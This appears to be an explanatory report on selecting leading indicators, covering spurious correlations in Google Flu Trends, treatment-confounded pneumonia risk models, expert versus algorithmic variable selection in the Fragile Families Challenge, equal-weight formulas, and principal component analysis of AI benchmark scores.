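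### Series that trend together

Chance matches become much more common when the target and the candidate both trend upward. Suppose a steady upward trend accounts for 80 percent of the variance of each series, and the rest is unrelated noise. The target will then have a correlation of about 0.8 with every candidate that has a similar trend, whatever the candidate measures, so strong matches are no longer as rare as one in 1,000.

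The statistician Udny Yule described such "nonsense correlations" in 1926. In his best-known example, the share of English marriages held in the Church of England and the death rate both fell over several decades, and the two were very strongly correlated. In 1974 the economists Clive Granger and Paul Newbold showed that series without a steady trend can also cause this problem. They simulated pairs of unrelated random walks, in which each value is the previous value plus a random step. A standard test found a statistically significant relationship in most of the pairs.

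One correction is differencing, which means replacing each value with the change since the previous one. This turns a steady trend into a constant and a random walk into a series of unrelated steps, so most of the false correlation disappears. *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (Yang, Santillana and Kou, 2015) shows how much this can matter. In the 2012–13 season, Google Flu Trends had a correlation of 0.93 with the official figures. Repeating the previous week's official figure did almost as well, at 0.92, because flu usually changes slowly. But for week-to-week changes, the correlations were 0.50 for Google Flu Trends and 0.13 for the previous week's figure. So the search data helped show whether flu was rising or falling, even though Google's estimates of its level were badly wrong that season.

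Differencing does not reduce chance matches among many candidates. It also magnifies measurement errors and can discard a real long-run relationship. Taking weekly changes does not remove a shared season either, since flu and searches for basketball both increase in early winter. An analyst can compare each week with the same week a year earlier, but needs several more years of data to do this well.

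Held-out data are a better remedy for chance matches. Of the 50,000 unrelated candidates that exceeded 0.68 in the earlier example, only about 25 would do so again in the same direction on 20 new observations. This works only if the analyst doesn't use the new observations to choose again. Held-out data from the same conditions as the original data also can't show what happens when conditions change.

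### Winter terms and a changing search engine

A search term that follows the winter season will pass a held-out test if the test data come from winter. Lazer and colleagues call the original model "part flu detector, part winter detector", which would explain why it missed an outbreak that began in spring.

The make-up of the model is good evidence for this. Cook and colleagues found that searches for complications such as pneumonia, for antibiotics and for related diseases such as strep throat supplied 70 percent of its search volume, while searches for flu symptoms supplied only 8 percent. During the pandemic, searches for "symptoms of flu" still followed the official figures closely, but searches for "symptoms of bronchitis" and "symptoms of pneumonia" fell below them. Winter may not be the whole explanation. Cook and colleagues also suggest that people with mild symptoms were unusually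 quick to see a doctor in the first weeks of the pandemic, which would have raised the official figures without a matching rise in searches.

Yang and colleagues show how much one unusual outbreak can help in selecting search terms. They used Google Correlate, a public tool that found the search terms most correlated with any series. When they gave it flu data up to March 2009, about 18 of the top 100 terms plainly had nothing to do with illness, including "college basketball standings", "march vacation" and "aloha ski". All of these disappeared when they added data up to May 2010, which included the pandemic and so helped much more than another ordinary winter would have.

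The later overestimates probably had a different cause. Lazer and colleagues think changes to Google's search engine are a more likely explanation than media coverage, which many people blamed because it can make healthy people search for flu. In June 2011 Google announced that it was suggesting additional searches to users, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever and cough. Both changes could increase searches about flu without more people having it. Lazer and colleagues accept that media coverage may have contributed in 2012–13, but they doubt that it explains errors lasting two years, since the 2009 version of the model also matched flu levels during earlier alarms about bird flu and swine flu.

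The timing fits this explanation, and Lazer and colleagues found that searches for flu treatments and for the difference between colds and flu closely followed the model's errors. But this evidence is circumstantial, because Google never released the terms or data that outsiders needed to test the explanation properly. If the explanation is right, the terms had a real connection to flu, not a chance one, and Google changed that connection when it improved its product.

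### Models that used recent official data

Despite these failures, search data improved flu estimates when combined with CDC data. Lazer and colleagues found an average error of 0.49 percentage points of doctor visits for Google Flu Trends alone, 0.31 for a model using past CDC figures and the time of year, and 0.23 for a model that combined the two sources.

Yang and colleagues extended this with a model called ARGO. It uses 100 search terms and the previous 52 weeks of official figures, and every week it recalculates the weight of each input from the latest two years of data. The method penalises large weights, which pushes most of them to zero, so on average only 14 search terms had a nonzero weight in any week. The table shows the size of ARGO's errors (root mean squared error) relative to those from repeating the previous week's official figure.

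| Method | 2009–2015 | 2012–13 season |
|---|---|---|
| Previous week's official figure | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Google Flu Trends | 2.22 | 4.45 |
| Google Flu Trends plus the last three official figures | 0.91 | 1.28 |
| ARGO | 0.61 | 0.69 |

ARGO often gave spurious terms no weight and could adjust within weeks when search behaviour changed. It still missed the peak of the 2012–13 season by a week, compared with about four weeks for Google Flu Trends. These results may overstate how well ARGO would do in a new kind of outbreak, because Yang and colleagues designed the model after seeing how Google's had failed and tested it on the same seasons.

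Katsikopoulos and colleagues tested the simplest alternative, predicting that this week's figure will equal the latest one from the CDC. From 2007 to 2015 this rule had an average error of 0.20 percentage points, compared with 0.38 for Google Flu Trends. When they used the CDC's first estimates instead of its revised ones, the errors were 0.27 and 0.42. They assumed that the forecaster already has the previous week's figure, which comes out on Friday, but Lazer and colleagues found that even predictions from three-week-old CDC data were more accurate than Google's estimates.

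Anyone proposing a complicated indicator should compare it with a rule like this. But the rule can't give early warning, because it shows a rise only after the official figure has risen. Its low average error comes mostly from the many weeks in which little changes. The combined models are more promising for detecting an outbreak early because they keep the information that searches provide about changes.

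### What expert review would have caught

Having an expert read the top 100 terms would not have changed the original model. The expert would have removed "high school basketball" immediately, but the numerical cut-off had already excluded it, and the 45 terms that remained looked sensible.

A more demanding reviewer would have asked why each term should rise with flu. An epidemiologist might well have noticed how much the model depended on pneumonia, antibiotics and strep throat, and asked whether people would search for these as often in a summer outbreak. That question could have exposed the model's main weakness before 2009, although it is easier to think of in hindsight. Simple rules can help too. *Using web search queries to monitor influenza-like illness*, a Dutch study, dropped six of its 26 terms because they contained a year. A term such as "flu 2016" may match that year's outbreak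 very well, but few people will search for it later.

Experts can also choose terms that seem relevant but track a different illness. For *Using Google Trends for Influenza Surveillance in South China*, researchers in Guangdong province picked terms such as "common cold" and "cough" based partly on common knowledge about flu. People also search for these terms when they have other infections, which may peak at a different time of year. Comparing searches for each term with past flu data would show whether they track flu.

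Expert reviewers might also have predicted the wrong problem. Google's engineers warned before the pandemic that searches by worried but healthy people could inflate the estimates, but during the pandemic the estimates were far too low. Reviewers in 2009 would have considered searches for flu treatments an excellent choice, and they could not have known how Google would change its search engine in 2011 and 2012.

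Regularly comparing the estimates with the official figures would have been a better way to detect that change. Lazer and colleagues found that one week's error helped to predict the next week's, so Google could have noticed within a few months that its estimates were consistently too high and adjusted them.

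## A pneumonia risk model: a real correlation that clinicians had to reinterpret

In the mid-1990s, researchers on a project based at the University of Pittsburgh tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could admit the high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and more comfortable. Using one of the prediction methods, they found that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The pattern was real, but a doctor who relied on it to decide whom to send home would have endangered patients with asthma.

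In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that these patients died less often than average. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher than average.

### Predictions from hospital patients

The project had data on 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 US hospitals in 1987 and 1988. About 11 percent of them died. The database held more than 250 pieces of information on each patient, and clinical experts chose 46 that they knew or suspected were related to death from pneumonia, according to Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*. These variables were the candidate indicators, and death in hospital was the target. Asthma was one of the 46 variables,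 but none of them recorded what treatment a patient received.

The researchers built their models on 9,847 randomly chosen patients and tested them on the other 4,352. They compared eight methods, including neural networks and logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each variable a weight. Another method produced if-then rules, such as one that classed a patient as high risk if their systolic blood pressure was below 60.

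Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) describe the rule-based method in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*. Wrongly classing a patient as low risk is much worse than admitting someone unnecessarily, so they penalised the first mistake more heavily. When the penalty was 30 times as large, the rules classed 1,521 of the test patients as low risk, and 15 of them died, a death rate of about 1 percent. This was roughly the rate the project's clinicians wanted.

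This apparently excellent result came from 1,521 patients who had all been in hospital. Ambrosino and colleagues acknowledged assuming that such patients would be no more likely to die if doctors treated them at home. The asthma rule shows how that assumption can fail. A heavier penalty for missed deaths would not have solved the problem, because intensive care had already prevented many of the deaths that would have counted against the rule.

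### How treatment can reverse a risk factor

The invented figures below show how this can happen. In them, asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, intensive care greatly reduces the risk of death, and most patients with asthma get intensive care while most others don't. For simplicity, within each row, the patients in intensive care were no sicker to begin with than those in ordinary care.

| Invented example | Intensive care | Ordinary care | All patients |
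|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 45 of 900 died (5%) | 20 of 100 died (20%) | 65 of 1,000 died (6.5%) |
| Without asthma | 3 of 100 died (3%) | 108 of 900 died (12%) | 111 of 1,000 died (11.1%) |

With either kind of care, patients with asthma are more likely to die than other patients. But they are less likely to die overall, because 90 percent of them get the better care. Researchers call this confounding by treatment, because the effect of the care is mixed up with the effect of asthma.

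A model given only the last column will correctly predict fewer deaths among patients with asthma. If the hospital then moves all of them to ordinary care because they seem low-risk, deaths in this group will rise from 65 to 200 per 1,000.

The correlation is still useful for predicting deaths as long as care stays the same. The company MediQual collected the data mainly to calculate hospitals' death rates, adjusted for how ill their patients were. For that purpose, it is arguably right to expect fewer deaths among patients with asthma, since they normally get intensive care. The correlation becomes misleading when a doctor uses it to decide who needs intensive care, because that decision changes the care that produced the correlation.

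### Why an out-of-sample test could not reveal the problem

An out-of-sample test can expose chance matches like those among Google's search terms, but it would not have exposed the asthma problem. The test patients came from the same hospitals and years as the training patients, so those with asthma had also received intensive care and died less often. A model corrected to treat asthma as a danger would probably have done slightly worse on the test.

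More data of the same kind wouldn't have helped either. With ten times as many patients, the researchers could have estimated the death rate under existing care more precisely, but they would have been no closer to knowing what would happen to patients with asthma if they were treated at home. In a talk, Caruana (2017) imagined a model built from the records of a million patients that did very well on test data. He argued that it would still be unsafe to use unless a human expert could understand and edit it first.

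The researchers needed different data. Treatment records would have let them compare patients who got similar care, and a randomised trial would have shown directly whether the model's recommendations were safe. Cooper and colleagues recommended running such trials before anyone relied on the predictions. Data on patients treated at home would also have helped, although doctors tend to send home those who seem least ill. Caruana and colleagues note that it is usually unethical to change patients' care just to get better data.

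### Why a readable model helped

People noticed the problem because they could read the rules, and "asthma lowers the risk of death" is obviously strange to anyone who knows some medicine. The logistic regression model had the same mistake, a negative weight on asthma, which the researchers could easily change to zero or a positive number. The neural networks had almost certainly learned the pattern too, but nobody could see it by looking at them.

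Caruana and colleagues say the researchers could have corrected the neural networks' error about asthma, for example by removing patients with asthma from the data and retraining the networks. The researchers decided against using neural networks because they didn't know what other similar errors the networks contained. For instance, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive unusually intensive care, and a network might then associate pregnancy with low risk.

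They gave up some accuracy by being cautious. A common measure of accuracy is the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. On one set of pneumonia data, the neural network had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression had 0.77. On the data from the 14,199 patients, the difference was only about 0.02.

In a 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model to data from the same 14,199 patients. It calculates a separate risk score for each variable and for a few pairs of variables, then adds up the scores. People can view each set of scores as a graph and edit it. The model had an AUC of 0.857, slightly higher than the four other methods they tried, so on this problem they did not have to give up accuracy to get a readable model.

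The new model also gave lower risk scores to patients with asthma. It did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, a problem the 1990s researchers had not recognised. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more intensive care, but they recommend investigating this before changing the model. This seems right, since the data alone can't show whether they are correct.

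Their explanation for asthma deserves similar caution, because the paper gives no figures on how often patients with and without asthma went to intensive care. The explanation is very plausible and fits what doctors know about asthma. Even if it is correct, a clinician would still have to estimate how large the positive weight on asthma should be, or find other data.

### Testing whether clinicians' judgement improves a model

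The asthma story is a single example, chosen because the expert correction seems so clearly right. In *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019) ran a more systematic test, using the records of 24,508 intensive care patients treated at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2008. A computer program used 17 variables to produce 126 rules for predicting death in hospital. Each rule described a group of patients, such as those in a certain age range with low blood pressure.

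Fifteen clinicians in San Francisco then rated, on a five-point scale, whether patients in each group were more or less likely to die than patients in general. They could not see how many patients in the group had died. Each clinician took 41 minutes on average to rate all the rules. Gennatas and colleagues ranked the rules by the clinicians' average rating and again by the actual death rate, and measured disagreement by the difference between a rule's two ranks.

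The clinicians mostly agreed with the data, but some of the largest disagreements revealed problems with it. One was a coding error. The database gave patients on breathing tubes the lowest consciousness score because staff could not test their responses. Clinicians thought patients with such low scores were in grave danger. They were right about those without a tube, 28 percent of whom died, but only 19 percent of those with a tube did.

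Another problem was that a measure of how well the lungs supply the blood with oxygen was missing for 54 percent of patients, and the researchers had filled the gaps with the average. Most patients with missing values had no breathing tube, so the model could use the measure to guess who had one. The measure was the most important variable for predicting both the deaths and the clinicians' ratings, but for different reasons, as the clinicians were thinking about lung function. A reviewer who only checked whether the model relied on sensible variables could easily have missed this problem.

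Gennatas and colleagues then removed the rules with the most disagreement and tested the model again. Removing these rules made predictions worse for other patients from the original data, but better for a recoded version of the same patients' records and for new patients from 2008 to 2012. Models with fewer rules also needed less data. They reached their best accuracy on the recoded or later records with about 400 patients, compared with about 800 for models that used all the rules.

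These results are good evidence that expert review can help when conditions change, and that an ordinary out-of-sample test can miss the benefit. But all the patients came from one hospital, and part of the improvement may come from avoiding quirks in how its database recorded them. Gennatas and colleagues also say that a separate dataset is needed to decide how many rules to remove. With only the original data, keeping all the rules would have seemed best.

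### When experts are wrong

Experts can also reject a pattern that is surprising but true. Gennatas and colleagues examined the 12 rules with the largest disagreements. They attributed three of the disagreements to problems with the data, but in six the clinicians seemed to have misjudged the risk. The clinicians overestimated the danger of being over 80 for patients who were otherwise in fairly good condition, and underestimated the danger of high blood levels of urea or bilirubin, which earlier research had linked to death. The other three rules involved low consciousness scores, so those disagreements may reflect the coding error.

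Disagreement with experts is a reason to investigate a rule, but it does not by itself show that the rule is wrong. When Gennatas and colleagues kept only the 53 rules on which the clinicians agreed most closely with the data, predictions for recoded and later records got worse again, because the strictest review had removed useful information along with the errors.

The opposite danger is that people invent a reason for a meaningless pattern. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Interpreting Interpretability*. They gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and graphs explaining its predictions. Some of the graphs came from the kind of readable model that Caruana, a coauthor, had used for pneumonia. The researchers had changed the recorded age of 10 percent of the high earners to 38, which produced a meaningless spike in predicted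 income at that age.

Only four of the 11 participants expressed confusion or suspicion about the spike. One participant noticed it and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants noticed between two and three of the six problems the researchers had set for them.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw graphs with the variable names scrambled, so that the least important variables appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, and one of them defended its nonsensical reasons for predicting a high income as sensible. They rated the model about as ready for use as the others did, and across both groups about two-thirds thought it was ready.

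More experienced participants tended to be more sceptical, but sceptical users are not necessarily more accurate. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) observed 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists using a similar tool. The experts were more cautious, but they answered 74 percent of questions about the model's outputs correctly, compared with 81 percent for the novices. With so few participants, this difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

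These studies tested data scientists, and clinicians might be better at spotting an odd pattern in medical data. Still, the results are a reason to ask experts what they expect before showing them the data, as Gennatas and colleagues did. A clinician who has said beforehand that asthma should raise the risk can't convince themselves that they expected the opposite. If they offer an explanation for the surprise, someone should check it against other evidence, such as intensive care records.

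People could make a mistake like the one in the asthma rule when they judge an AI system's risk. Suppose a company restricts who can use a model, blocks dangerous requests and monitors users closely, and there are few recorded harms. The model may be harmless, or the safeguards may be preventing harm, so the low number of recorded harms doesn't show that the company can safely remove the safeguards.

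## The Fragile Families Challenge: expert and algorithmic selection compared

Gennatas and colleagues asked clinicians to review rules that a program had already found. The Fragile Families Challenge, a competition that sociologists at Princeton University ran in 2017, allows a more direct comparison because an expert and many algorithms each chose variables to predict the same outcomes for the same families.

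The data came from a long-running study of children born in large US cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers interviewed parents at the child's birth and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15, and in later rounds also interviewed teachers and the children. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues held the competition after the age-15 data had come in but before outside researchers could see them (*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, 2020).

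They gave participants 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age 9. About 73 percent of the entries were blank, partly because some families missed interviews and partly because many questions applied only to some people. Participants also received six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families:

- the child's grade point average
- the child's grit, or perseverance
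- whether the family had been evicted
- material hardship, such as going hungry or leaving bills unpaid for lack of money
- whether the child's main caregiver had been laid off
- whether the caregiver had taken part in job training

The task was to predict these outcomes for the other half. Participants could check their accuracy on some of those families during the competition. The organisers kept three-eighths of all the families for a final out-of-sample test, and nobody saw those results until the end. Teams could use any method, and 160 submitted valid entries. Low accuracy would therefore be hard to blame on one researcher's lack of skill.

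The task was easier than real forecasting in one respect, because participants could learn from families whose children had already reached 15 in the same years and cities.

### The best entries and a four-variable model

Salganik and colleagues measured accuracy with a version of R² that compares a model's squared errors with those from predicting the average for everyone. Perfect predictions score 1, and predictions no better than the average score 0. Unlike the squared correlation in the flu studies, this measure penalises estimates that are consistently too high or too low, and it can be negative.

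The best entries had an R² of about 0.2 for material hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. For grades, predicting the average for every child gave a typical error (root mean squared error) of 0.65 grade points. An R² of 0.2 reduces that to about 0.58, an improvement of little use to a school trying to identify which nine-year-olds will struggle.

Several of these winning entries came from statistical screening. In *Winning Models for Grade Point Average, Grit, and Layoff*, Rigobon, Jahani and colleagues screened more than 12,000 variables by how much information each gave about the outcome. They also used LASSO, a form of regression that sets the weights of many variables to zero. Their predictions were at most 20 percent better than predicting the average.

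For comparison, a domain expert chose four variables for a simple regression. Three described the mother when the child was born: her race or ethnicity, marital status and education. The fourth was the outcome measured at age 9, or a closely related measure. Salganik and colleagues found that the best entries were only slightly more accurate than this model, and that many of the others were less accurate.

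This is strong evidence that thousands of extra variables and complicated methods added little. It is weaker evidence that expertise helped, because an algorithm limited to four variables might have done about as well as the expert. Much of the expert model's success may also come from the age-9 measure, which someone untrained in sociology might have chosen. In flu forecasting, repeating the latest official figure was a similarly strong rule.

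The results are especially discouraging for anyone who wants warning of uncommon events. In the training data, only 6 percent of families had been evicted, while 21 percent of caregivers had been laid off and 23 percent had been in job training. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that these differences in frequency make R² hard to compare across the three outcomes. But for all three, the entries made large errors for families who experienced the event and small errors for the rest. A model that gives nearly every family a low probability of eviction will be close to right for most of them but will fail to identify those who are evicted.

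The teams used many different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, and averaging them did not improve accuracy much.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 families from the study in depth to find out why some lives were so hard to predict (*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, 2024). Some obstacles would remain however the variables were selected. For example, if a parent fell ill when the child was 12, none of the variables from birth to age 9 could have recorded it.

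### Asking people which variables matter

In a study reported in 2019, Anna Filippova and colleagues, who also took part in the Challenge, tested whether human knowledge could improve the algorithms. They surveyed experts and laypeople about how important different variables were for each outcome. They used the answers to shorten the list of variables before fitting a model, to give the variables scores that the model used, or both.

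Cutting the list made predictions less accurate. Using the scores alone made predictions marginally less accurate than leaving the scores out. Filippova and colleagues concluded that human help was "not obviously helpful", although they thought other ways of using it might work.

This result is compatible with the success of the expert's four variables. The four-variable model shows how much accuracy remains when a forecaster discards almost all the variables, while Filippova and colleagues' test shows whether a method that can use many variables improves when people narrow its choices. Suppose, with invented figures, that an algorithm scores 0.20 with all the variables and 0.18 with only those that people consider important, while the expert's regression scores 0.17. The four variables are then nearly as good as thousands, even though the algorithm is less accurate when people choose its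 variables.

There are also plausible reasons why the cuts would do harm. Methods such as LASSO can already give useless variables no weight, so removing those variables beforehand gains little, while removing a useful one loses information. People may also judge each variable on its own. Family income matters a lot to material hardship, but it may add little once a model includes the hardship the family reported when the child was 9. A less obvious variable could add more because it contains information the others lack.

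Algorithms were not reliably better at choosing which variables to keep. Another participant used a data-driven procedure to reduce the number of variables. Compared with using all of them, this improved predictions for job training but not for the other five outcomes.

### Four tasks for people or formulas

Psychologists have compared human judgement with formulas since at least 1954, when Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Meehl distinguished collecting information from combining it into a prediction, since a person may be good at one and bad at the other. For leading indicators, it helps to divide the work further into proposing candidates, choosing among them, weighting them and making the final forecast. The table shows who or what did the last three steps in each of five approaches.

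| Approach | Choosing | Weighting | Final forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-variable model in the Challenge | Domain expert | Regression | Formula |
| Winning entries for grades, grit and layoff | Algorithms | Algorithms | Formula |
| Filippova and colleagues' shortened lists | Experts and laypeople | Algorithms | Formula |
| A clinician's own prediction | Clinician | Clinician | Clinician |
| Equal-weight model | People | Fixed rule | Formula |

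Studies in which formulas outperformed clinicians mostly compared ways of combining information, and the studies' designers had often already chosen the variables. These studies are therefore limited evidence for letting algorithms choose indicators, though people sometimes cite them for that purpose. Similarly, the four-variable model's success doesn't show that the expert could have predicted a particular child's grades by intuition.

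### Proposing candidates

People proposed practically all the candidate variables in the Challenge. Social scientists had designed the survey around what they thought mattered in a child's life, so even the most automated entry searched a list that experts had drawn up.

Even a good algorithm can't select an indicator based on a question that no survey asked. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, cite a study of births and adoptions in which a small survey gave better predictions than a much larger set of government records, largely because the survey asked people whether they intended to have children. Adding more records would not have replaced that question well.

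This is a good reason to ask experts for candidates, but it isn't a controlled comparison of experts with another source of ideas. The Challenge can't provide one either, since every team had the same data. The low accuracy of the teams' predictions also shows that a list of variables can cover what experts consider important and still leave most of the differences between people unexplained.

### Choosing among candidates

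The evidence on selection is more mixed. Because six outcomes are few to generalise from, Cantrell and colleagues used data from the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, from the child's height to whether the home was dark inside.

For each outcome, the researchers tried up to 15,160 models. The models used between 1 and 50 variables, which a program chose from more than 15,000 by how strongly each was related to the outcome. To keep luck from inflating the best model's score, the researchers fitted the models on one group of families, chose the best model on a second and measured its accuracy on a third, then rotated the groups' roles.

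The median R² was 0.03, and for 31 percent of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. A few outcomes were much easier to predict, including whether the child's parents were married to each other (0.63) and household income (0.53).

Cantrell and colleagues then compared each winner with a regression on the single variable that had the strongest linear relationship to the outcome. The median gain from the complicated procedure was 0.01, and even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes it was only 0.06. For 31 percent of outcomes, the single variable did better than the winner. The procedure could have chosen the one-variable model in these cases, but it picked another because of chance differences between groups of families.

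An algorithm also chose the single variable, so these results favour short lists over long ones but don't show that experts choose better. A person did help in predicting height. The algorithm's best single predictor was the child's sex, which gave an R² of 0.33. When the researchers added a second variable by hand, the child's height percentile at age 9, R² rose to 0.62, the same as the winning model's.

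This pair works because a percentile compares a child with others of the same age and sex. It therefore helps a lot in predicting whether a boy will be taller than other boys at 15, but little in predicting whether he will be taller than a girl. A person who understands growth can see immediately that the two variables complement each other, which a program that ranks variables one at a time can miss. An automatic search could reach the same accuracy, though, as the winning model shows. The researchers chose this example because the complicated model had an unusually large advantage there, and height is better understood than most social outcomes.

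Outcomes that combined several survey answers were also more predictable, with a median R² of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for the rest. Cantrell and colleagues had expected this, for the same reason that an index of economic series is steadier than most of its components.

These results are preliminary. They come from 2,121 families, half of the total, and the researchers are saving the other half for a final test after other scientists have reviewed the work. They also used standard methods, and newer ones that first train on many other tables of data might do better. But on the outcomes that both studies covered, their models were about as accurate as the Challenge's winning models, so the low scores are probably not due to a careless search.

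### Weighting them

The best-known argument for simple weights is *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, which the psychologist Robyn Dawes published in 1979. In the models he recommended, people choose the variables and say whether each should raise or lower the prediction. A formula then adds the variables with equal weights.

The invented example below uses three variables to predict which of two children will get better grades. It puts the variables on the same scale by subtracting each variable's average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how much the values vary. It also reverses the sign of absence, which should lower grades.

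| Variable | Average | Standard deviation | Child A | Child B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading score at age 9 | 100 | 15 | 115 → +1.0 | 94 → −0.4 |
| School days missed | 8 | 4 | 12 → −1.0 | 6 → +0.5 |
| Mother's years of education | 13 | 2 | 14 → +0.5 | 15 → +1.0 |
| **Total** | | | **+0.5** | **+1.1** |

The formula predicts better grades for child B. If reading had three times the weight of the mother's education, and absence twice the weight, the totals would be 1.5 for A and 0.8 for B, and the formula would predict better grades for A. So the choice of weights can change the prediction for a particular pair of children.

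The weights matter much less across a large group. If each pair of variables has a correlation of 0.3 after the reversal, the equal-weight and 3-2-1 totals have a correlation of 0.97, so the two formulas would rank most children similarly. Getting a direction wrong is far more harmful. If someone forgot to reverse the sign for absence, their totals would have a correlation of only 0.47 with the correct equal-weight totals. Dawes's division of labour therefore makes sense, provided that people know the directions. The right direction can depend on what the prediction is for, as the asthma rule shows.

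Dawes compared human judges, equal weights and weights from regression. The table gives some of his results as correlations between predictions and outcomes.

| Prediction | Human judges, on average | Equal weights | Regression, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether patients were neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades of graduate students in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
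| Later faculty ratings of students in Oregon | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the judges in all three cases. They also beat regression for the two groups of students, each of which had only about 100 people. With so few students, regression partly fits its weights to chance patterns, as Auerbach's did for the business cycle. The psychiatric data covered 861 patients, enough for regression to do better than equal weights. The Oregon comparison is somewhat unfair to the judges because it includes only students whom the admissions committee had accepted, leaving out the applicants the committee rated lowest.

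Equal weights are therefore a sensible default when there are few past outcomes and people are confident about the direction of each indicator's relationship to the outcome. People still need to choose the variables well, because if two of three indicators measure nearly the same thing, equal weights effectively count it twice.

### Making the final forecast

The evidence against unaided judgement is strongest for the final forecast. Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared how well clinicians and formulas predicted outcomes such as success in training or recovery from mental illness. The formulas did at least as well as the clinicians in nearly all of them.

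In 2000, William Grove and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 136 studies comparing predictions made by formulas and by clinicians. Formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, and clinicians were substantially better in 6 to 16 percent. In many of the rest, the two were about equally accurate. Formulas kept their advantage even when clinicians had more experience, and clinicians did relatively worse when they had information from interviews.

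One reason is that people are inconsistent. Dawes described formulas that copied the weights judges seemed to be using. For the Illinois students, the formulas' predictions had an average correlation of 0.50 with actual grades, compared with 0.33 for the judges' own predictions. The formulas used no information that the judges lacked, but they applied the same weights every time.

A formula can still leave out an important fact. In Meehl's example, a formula predicts that a man will probably go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg, so anyone who knows this should ignore the formula. However, people who are allowed to overrule a formula whenever they see a special reason tend to find too many such reasons, and some of their corrections make good predictions worse.

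*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* recommends asking people how much the formula's forecast should change because of information that they have and the formula lacks, rather than asking for their own forecast. The paper argues mathematically that this leads to more accurate predictions if people make random errors when they combine information. If people combined information perfectly consistently, both questions would work equally well. Even someone whose own forecasts are worse than the formula's can therefore improve the formula's forecasts. For example, an epidemiologist might predict next week's doctor visits no better than a flu model does, but could still adjust the model's forecast to account for a school closure.

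## AI benchmarks: screening when most scores rise together

An AI model that scores well on one benchmark usually scores well on the others, so when analysts screen benchmarks by correlation, nearly all of them pass. In the Fragile Families Challenge, by contrast, most of the survey variables predicted almost nothing.

Such a screen uses a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. An analyst picks one column as the target, such as a test of hacking skills, and looks for other columns that predict it. Before doing this, it helps to know how much of the table a single number per model can reproduce.

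### Principal component analysis on a small table

Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces many columns of scores with a few weighted sums that keep as much of the variation between models as possible. The table below shows five models' scores, in percent, on three benchmarks. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) collected the scores for *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, BBH consists of difficult reasoning tasks, and MMLU-Pro asks exam questions in many subjects.

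| Model | IFEval | BBH | MMLU-Pro | First component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86 | 73 | 56 | +2.2 |
| Phi-3-medium | 64 | 64 | 47 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 74 | 60 | 39 | +0.8 |
| Llama-2-70B | 50 | 30 | 24 | −1.5 |
| Gemma-2B | 27 | 32 | 14 | −2.4 |

The analyst first puts the columns on the same scale, as in Dawes's equal-weight models. Qwen2.5-72B's scores become 1.27, 1.21 and 1.31. The analyst then calculates the correlations between the columns, which here are 0.89, 0.94 and 0.96.

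PCA then finds the weights that make the weighted sum vary most across models, subject to their squares adding up to 1. Because the three columns are similar, their weights are almost equal: 0.57, 0.58 and 0.59. For Qwen2.5-72B, the sum is 0.57 × 1.27 + 0.58 × 1.21 + 0.59 × 1.31, or about 2.2.

Each rescaled column has a variance of 1, so the total variance is 3. The first component has a variance of 2.86, or 95 percent of the total. A single number leaves out the other 5 percent. For example, Phi-3-medium and Gemma-2-9B have nearly the same overall score, but Gemma is better at following instructions and Phi is better at exam questions.

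A common factor is a single underlying quantity that accounts for most of the variation in many scores. It is unusually strong here because the five models differ so much in ability. The best-known larger analysis, *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024), used about 100 public models. According to Pimpale and colleagues, the first component in that analysis accounted for about 80 percent of the variance.

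Ruan and colleagues proposed that a few underlying capabilities determine a model's scores, and that families of models differ only in how efficiently they turn training compute (the calculation used in training) into those capabilities. They found that scores on simple benchmarks precisely predicted how models such as GPT-4 would do on agent tasks, in which a model takes many steps on its own. They also found that some abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly in large models followed a smooth S-shaped curve, which they could predict from small models. These results suggested that scores on easy tests could be leading indicators of success on hard ones.

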